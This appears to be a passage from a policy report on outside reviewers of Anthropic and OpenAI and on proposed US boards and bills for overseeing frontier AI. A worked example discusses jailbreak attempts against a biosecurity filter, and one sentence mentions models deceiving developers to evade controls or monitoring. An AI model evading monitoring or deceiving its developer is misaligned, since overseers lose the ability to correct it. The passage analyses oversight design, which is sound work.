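Reviewers can also expose differences between what a company tells the public and what it believes. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company that expects an outsider to compare the two versions has a reason to keep them consistent. Publicity added to that incentive,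 since NPR reported that METR's findings had prompted calls for new regulation.

One argument for working inside the companies is that reviewers can start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model arrive too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Tetlock's experiments also favour early involvement, since an engineer who knows METR may ask about next month's training run has not yet taken a position to defend, whereas someone who has finished writing a risk report has.

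### Consent and contract

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company, too small, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its office building also hosts some of them. Gyges thought that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The most important difference between METR and bank supervisors is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, because their authority comes from the law.

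METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which reviewers merely doing the company a favour would be unlikely to do. METR also does not need Anthropic's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it needs Anthropic's permission to review the company, and Transluce needs OpenAI's. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 for a fuller assessment, so it has some reason to remain on good terms. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had softened the wording of a review.

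The complaints at OpenAI are mostly about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone from raising a safety concern. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

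The assessors, like their critics, acknowledge the limits of their work. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that such assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight. It also cannot publish results about internal-only models, a particularly serious limit if Apollo is right about where the worst dangers arise. The Safety and Security Committee will see those results and may act on them, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. The Energy Secretary, by contrast, must explain to Congress any final refusal of a safety board's recommendation.

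These weaknesses have not yet been seriously tested. METR accepted in May, October and November that the risk was low, so Anthropic has not had to decide whether to use a model that METR considered too dangerous. If METR did reach that conclusion about a model, it could publish it with any evidence left after redaction, but Anthropic could keep using the model without giving a reason.

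## An advisory board for frontier AI, worked through

Anthropic and OpenAI can end their reviewers' access, and neither company has to respond to the reviewers' findings. A law could fix both problems by giving a board the right to see a developer's evidence and requiring a reply to its findings. No American law on frontier AI does this, and the main bills in Congress take different approaches.

### What the laws and bills provide

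In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state bills that followed put more weight on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained while legislators were still debating them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

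California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It also tells the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. This is the closest SB 53 comes to the advise-and-respond model, but the advice is about the law's wording, and the legislature does not have to answer it. New York's RAISE Act gives oversight of developers to an office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law creates a board whose recommendations a developer or an official must answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that the way California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

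Three federal bills go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill and sponsors | Who examines the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
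| MONITOR Act, by Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

On this account, none of the three relies on an advisory board. Their sponsors want enforcement. For example, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

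The FRONTIER Act shows why it can matter when a government power applies. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the July version, which let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objected that the same bill left the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. Both accounts of the bill can be right if the government could step in only after the developer had decided.

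The White House already reviews some models before release through a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. In August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable decisions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration had just finished its review framework but did not disclose its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and submitted edits, Fortune (2026) reported. In December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

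### Senator Warner's two boards

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed two boards. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a July bill, would create the first, an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the government's standards institute, NIST. Officials at five agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some from AI developers.

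The board would work out how to test whether a model's abilities pose a serious risk. It would also write best practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and how much developers should spend on safety research. Its duties do not include judging a particular company's safety case, and the provisions that set out those duties do not require anyone to reply to the board.

Under the same bill, developers would hand each frontier model to an NSA centre at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA would offer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, so a developer would have to wait for advice but could ignore it without giving a reason.

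On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Senator Ted Cruz objected, partly because he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges".

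This board would effectively be a regulator. So would the AI Safety Review Office proposed in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a lapsed federal bill that would have prohibited the deployment of risky models (summarised in the policy database AGORA, 2024). Legislators have proposed boards that write general guidance and boards that give orders. An advisory board that criticised individual safety cases would fall between the two, and might be easier for Cruz to accept because it would make no decisions.

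### One finding, two addressees

Suppose a developer has built a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon if it answered every question. The developer relies on a filter to detect and block requests for such help. In its safety case, the developer reports that testers made 300 separate attempts to get past the filter and none succeeded.

A board examines the safety case and finds that 300 failed attempts are too few. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, testers would still fail 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so the result cannot comfortably rule out that rate. At that rate, 10,000 attempts after release would produce about 100 successes. The developer's testers also worked by hand, whereas an attacker could use another AI model to write thousands of variations. The board concludes that the safety case does not show that the filter will hold,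 though it does not find that the filter will fail. It recommends three weeks of attacks by an independent team before release.

In design A, the board sends this recommendation to a regulator that can block the release and must publicly accept or reject the advice. If the regulator accepts, it can withhold approval until the independent team has finished, or let only vetted customers use the model in the meantime. If it rejects the advice, an official must sign a statement explaining why 300 attempts were enough.

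In design B, the board sends the same recommendation to the developer, which has the same duty to reply. The developer can pay for the test and delay the release. It can also accept the recommendation but release the model on schedule and run the test afterwards. That would pass the first three of the four tests of discipline, but it would leave the public exposed during the period the board was worried about.

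The board should separate its finding about the evidence from its advice about delay. In the ozone case, the court reviewed answers to scientific findings more strictly than policy judgements. If an AI regulator had to reply separately to the board's arithmetic, it could not use its views on innovation to obscure a weak answer.

### Which replies would arrive in time

The nuclear board's process allows 75 days from a draft recommendation to the Energy Secretary's answer, or 105 if the Secretary rejects the recommendation and the board immediately reaffirms it. The Transportation Secretary has 90 days to answer the NTSB. The table compares these periods with the gaps between flagship releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes that the process begins on the day the earlier model is released, which favors the boards.

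| Releases | Gap | Nuclear answer, 75 days | Nuclear decision after a dispute, 105 days | 90-day reply |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) to Opus 4.1 (5 August) | 75 days | Same day | 30 days late | 15 days late |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 111 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 73 days | 2 days late | 32 days late | 17 days late |
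| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.1 (12 November) | 97 days | In time | 8 days late | In time |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 29 days | 46 days late | 76 days late | 61 days late |

A disputed nuclear recommendation would have reached a final decision in only one of the five gaps. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its next major model, Mythos, in April 2026. That was at most 84 days after Opus 4.6, so a reply that took 90 days would also have come after the announcement.

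A real board would have less time, because developers finish a safety case shortly before release. Suppose the board gets access 45 days before release, as in Warner's September bill, and takes 20 days to reach its finding. On the nuclear calendar, the reply would come 50 days after release, or 80 days after release if there was a dispute. If the reply took 90 days, it would come 65 days after release. With the 21 days in Warner's July bill, the board would reach its finding only one day before release.

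The late answers would still have some value. An answer 50 days after one release would have come before the next flagship in four of the five gaps, and the developer might well reuse the same filter. But by then customers would have been using the first model for seven weeks.

The nuclear board's route for imminent threats has fewer steps but sets no deadline for the President's decision, which might therefore come after the release. The route would suit design A better if the finding went to an official who could act alone. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, though Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

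A shorter calendar could work. If the addressee had ten days to answer, the reply would arrive on day 30, and three weeks of independent testing would end on day 51, six days after the planned release. In design A, the regulator could order the six-day wait, and the developer would help it keep to the timetable because every day of indecision would delay the product. In design B, the developer loses nothing by delaying, because it can sell the model while it drafts its reply. Congress could forbid release until the developer has answered, but the developer could then reject the recommendation the day it arrived and release the model the same day.

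### Filling the seats

The argument for an advisory board rests on five premises: the board's members are in office, they get the information they need, the addressee replies before the model is released, the addressee loses something by refusing a recommendation, and someone with power acts on the recommendation and reply. A board might do some good even if one of these premises failed, as the nuclear board's letters have, but nobody could rely on it to do so.

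Vacancies silenced the nuclear board, and an AI board would also have to compete for members with some of the world's richest employers. Many people who can judge whether a filter will work are employed by a frontier developer or might want to be. Warner's July bill would let such people serve, but not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit their employer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. With so few competitors, delaying one company's model helps the others, so the rule could bar every industry member from voting on the decisions where the board most needs them.

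However, a board does not need many top experts, because finding gaps in other people's tests takes fewer people than running all the tests. METR's October reviewers found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's argument mainly by reading it closely. Under Warner's bill, the chair would nominate replacements and the remaining members would approve them, which would avoid the slow confirmations that emptied the nuclear board. This method is easier to defend for an advisory board than for a regulator, because the Constitution restricts who can appoint officials with significant federal authority.

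Keeping independent members may be harder than finding them. Under the same bill, a new member would lose the seat if the Commerce Secretary decided the member should not see classified information. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, members of a board in the executive branch also have little reason to expect protection from dismissal. The premise can be met if the board only needs its seats filled, but a board that can safely criticise the administration would probably have to answer to Congress, as GAO does.

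### Seeing the evidence

The government owns its weapons sites, so Congress can give the board access by requiring the Energy Secretary to cooperate. But a frontier developer owns its models and regards its training methods as trade secrets, so it could object that inspectors might leak them.

That is a better reason for limiting publication than for limiting inspection. The nuclear board reads classified material, and Warner's July bill would let his proposed board close its meetings to discuss proprietary information. Senator Adam Schiff of California wants the law to require every company to admit independent monitors (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A legal right of access would at least stop a developer from ending a review that had become inconvenient.

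Secrecy does more harm in design B, where the board addresses its recommendations to the developer. Most of the pressure on the developer then has to come from outsiders, who would see only the redacted version. They might have as much trouble judging the dispute as readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment did. A regulator, by contrast, can read the board's complete finding and act on it, even if the public version leaves out how the filter works.

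The board also needs to hear about problems that no safety case mentions, and it may not if the law defines incidents too narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, defined a critical safety incident without requiring actual harm, but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. State law covers those cases. A board that relied on incident reports under the federal draft might never have learned of them.

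### Answering before release

A ten-day reply would solve the timing problem only if the risks began at release. A board that set its schedule by the release date would miss the dangers of internal use that worry Apollo Research. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before both internal and external deployment.

A board could also start by reviewing the safeguards. A developer that plans to protect several models with one filter can submit the evidence for it months before any of them is ready. When each model is ready, the board can check only what has changed. The developer's engineers would also hear criticism before they had committed themselves, which is when people are most open to it, Tetlock's experiments suggest.

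Somebody would still have to decide which changes need a new review, since developers release many small updates. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and any substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That test is easy to apply, but a developer could weaken a filter without retraining the model, so the trigger for a new review should also include changes to safeguards.

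Under Design A, the regulator would have to answer the board as well as test models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release gate is only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, to keep pace with every frontier release. A regulator that was already late with its own tests would have trouble answering a board in ten days. If the law treated silence as approval, a model could be released because the regulator lacked the staff to reply. If it treated silence as refusal, the government's delays would hold up developers, who would lobby to abolish the board. Setting a short deadline without funding the staff to meet it would therefore be a mistake.

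### Making refusal expensive

Six days is a short wait for better evidence about a biological weapon, but it matters more when companies are competing. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 twelve days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 seventeen days after that. A company that accepted a six-day delay could lose much of its time ahead of its rivals. In the September debate, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching record stock market flotations would regulate themselves at the expense of their share value.

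Under design B, the careful developer waits while a rival that rejects similar advice does not. The board's criticism might embarrass the rival, but Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen's accounts suggests that a company can tolerate such embarrassment. A regulator can impose the same wait on every developer, which makes rivalry less of a reason to refuse, though companies would still complain about competitors in other countries.

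The First Amendment may also prevent Congress from requiring a developer to publish its refusals, as the Energy Secretary must. It limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to give opinions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a law requiring it to explain why it disagrees with a government board about catastrophic risk.

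Congress could reduce the danger by asking the developer for facts: whether it had run the recommended test, who carried it out, what they found and what the developer would do next. A court might accept that more readily than a demand for the company's views. The reply would contain less than an Energy Secretary's, but a developer would still find it awkward to publish "no independent test before release". Design A largely avoids the problem, because the regulator speaks for the government and Congress can require it to give reasons.

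### Finding someone to act

In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of campaign groups told senators that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. This is a serious objection to design B. If the developer refuses a recommendation, the board can appeal only to customers, journalists and legislators, and none of them can stop a release planned for the following week.

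Courts might later put some pressure on developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model caused the kind of harm the board had warned about, the victims' lawyers would want to use the developer's published refusal as evidence. But that liability might not cover harm from deliberate misuse, as in the example, and victims could sue only after being injured. The threat of a lawsuit is more likely to influence a developer whose insurers and investors read the board's findings than one that expects to win a race before any case reaches trial.

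Design A has different weaknesses. If a regulator already has evaluators and a veto, a board of advisers could look like a duplicate that takes scarce experts away from the regulator. The regulator can also reply without adopting the board's recommendations, as the FAA has done with dozens of the NTSB's.

The board would be most useful when the regulator was under pressure to approve a model. The Commerce Department both promotes and oversees American industry, and in 2026 three developers reportedly edited the review framework while the public could not read it. An official who wanted to resist a company or the White House could point to the board's finding, and one who gave in would have to sign the reasons. This might not change the decision, but in design A the official who reads the advice can stop the model and has no product to sell. In design B, only someone who wants to release the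 model can stop it.

<!-- Editor: the pages supplied for this section give no release dates for the models in the table, nothing on compelled speech, and only general descriptions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The release dates, the details of those two state laws, the sentence on constitutional appointments and the two First Amendment cases come from general knowledge, carry no source markers and need checking before publication. Gaps between releases from later in 2026 should be added to the table if dated sources are available. -->
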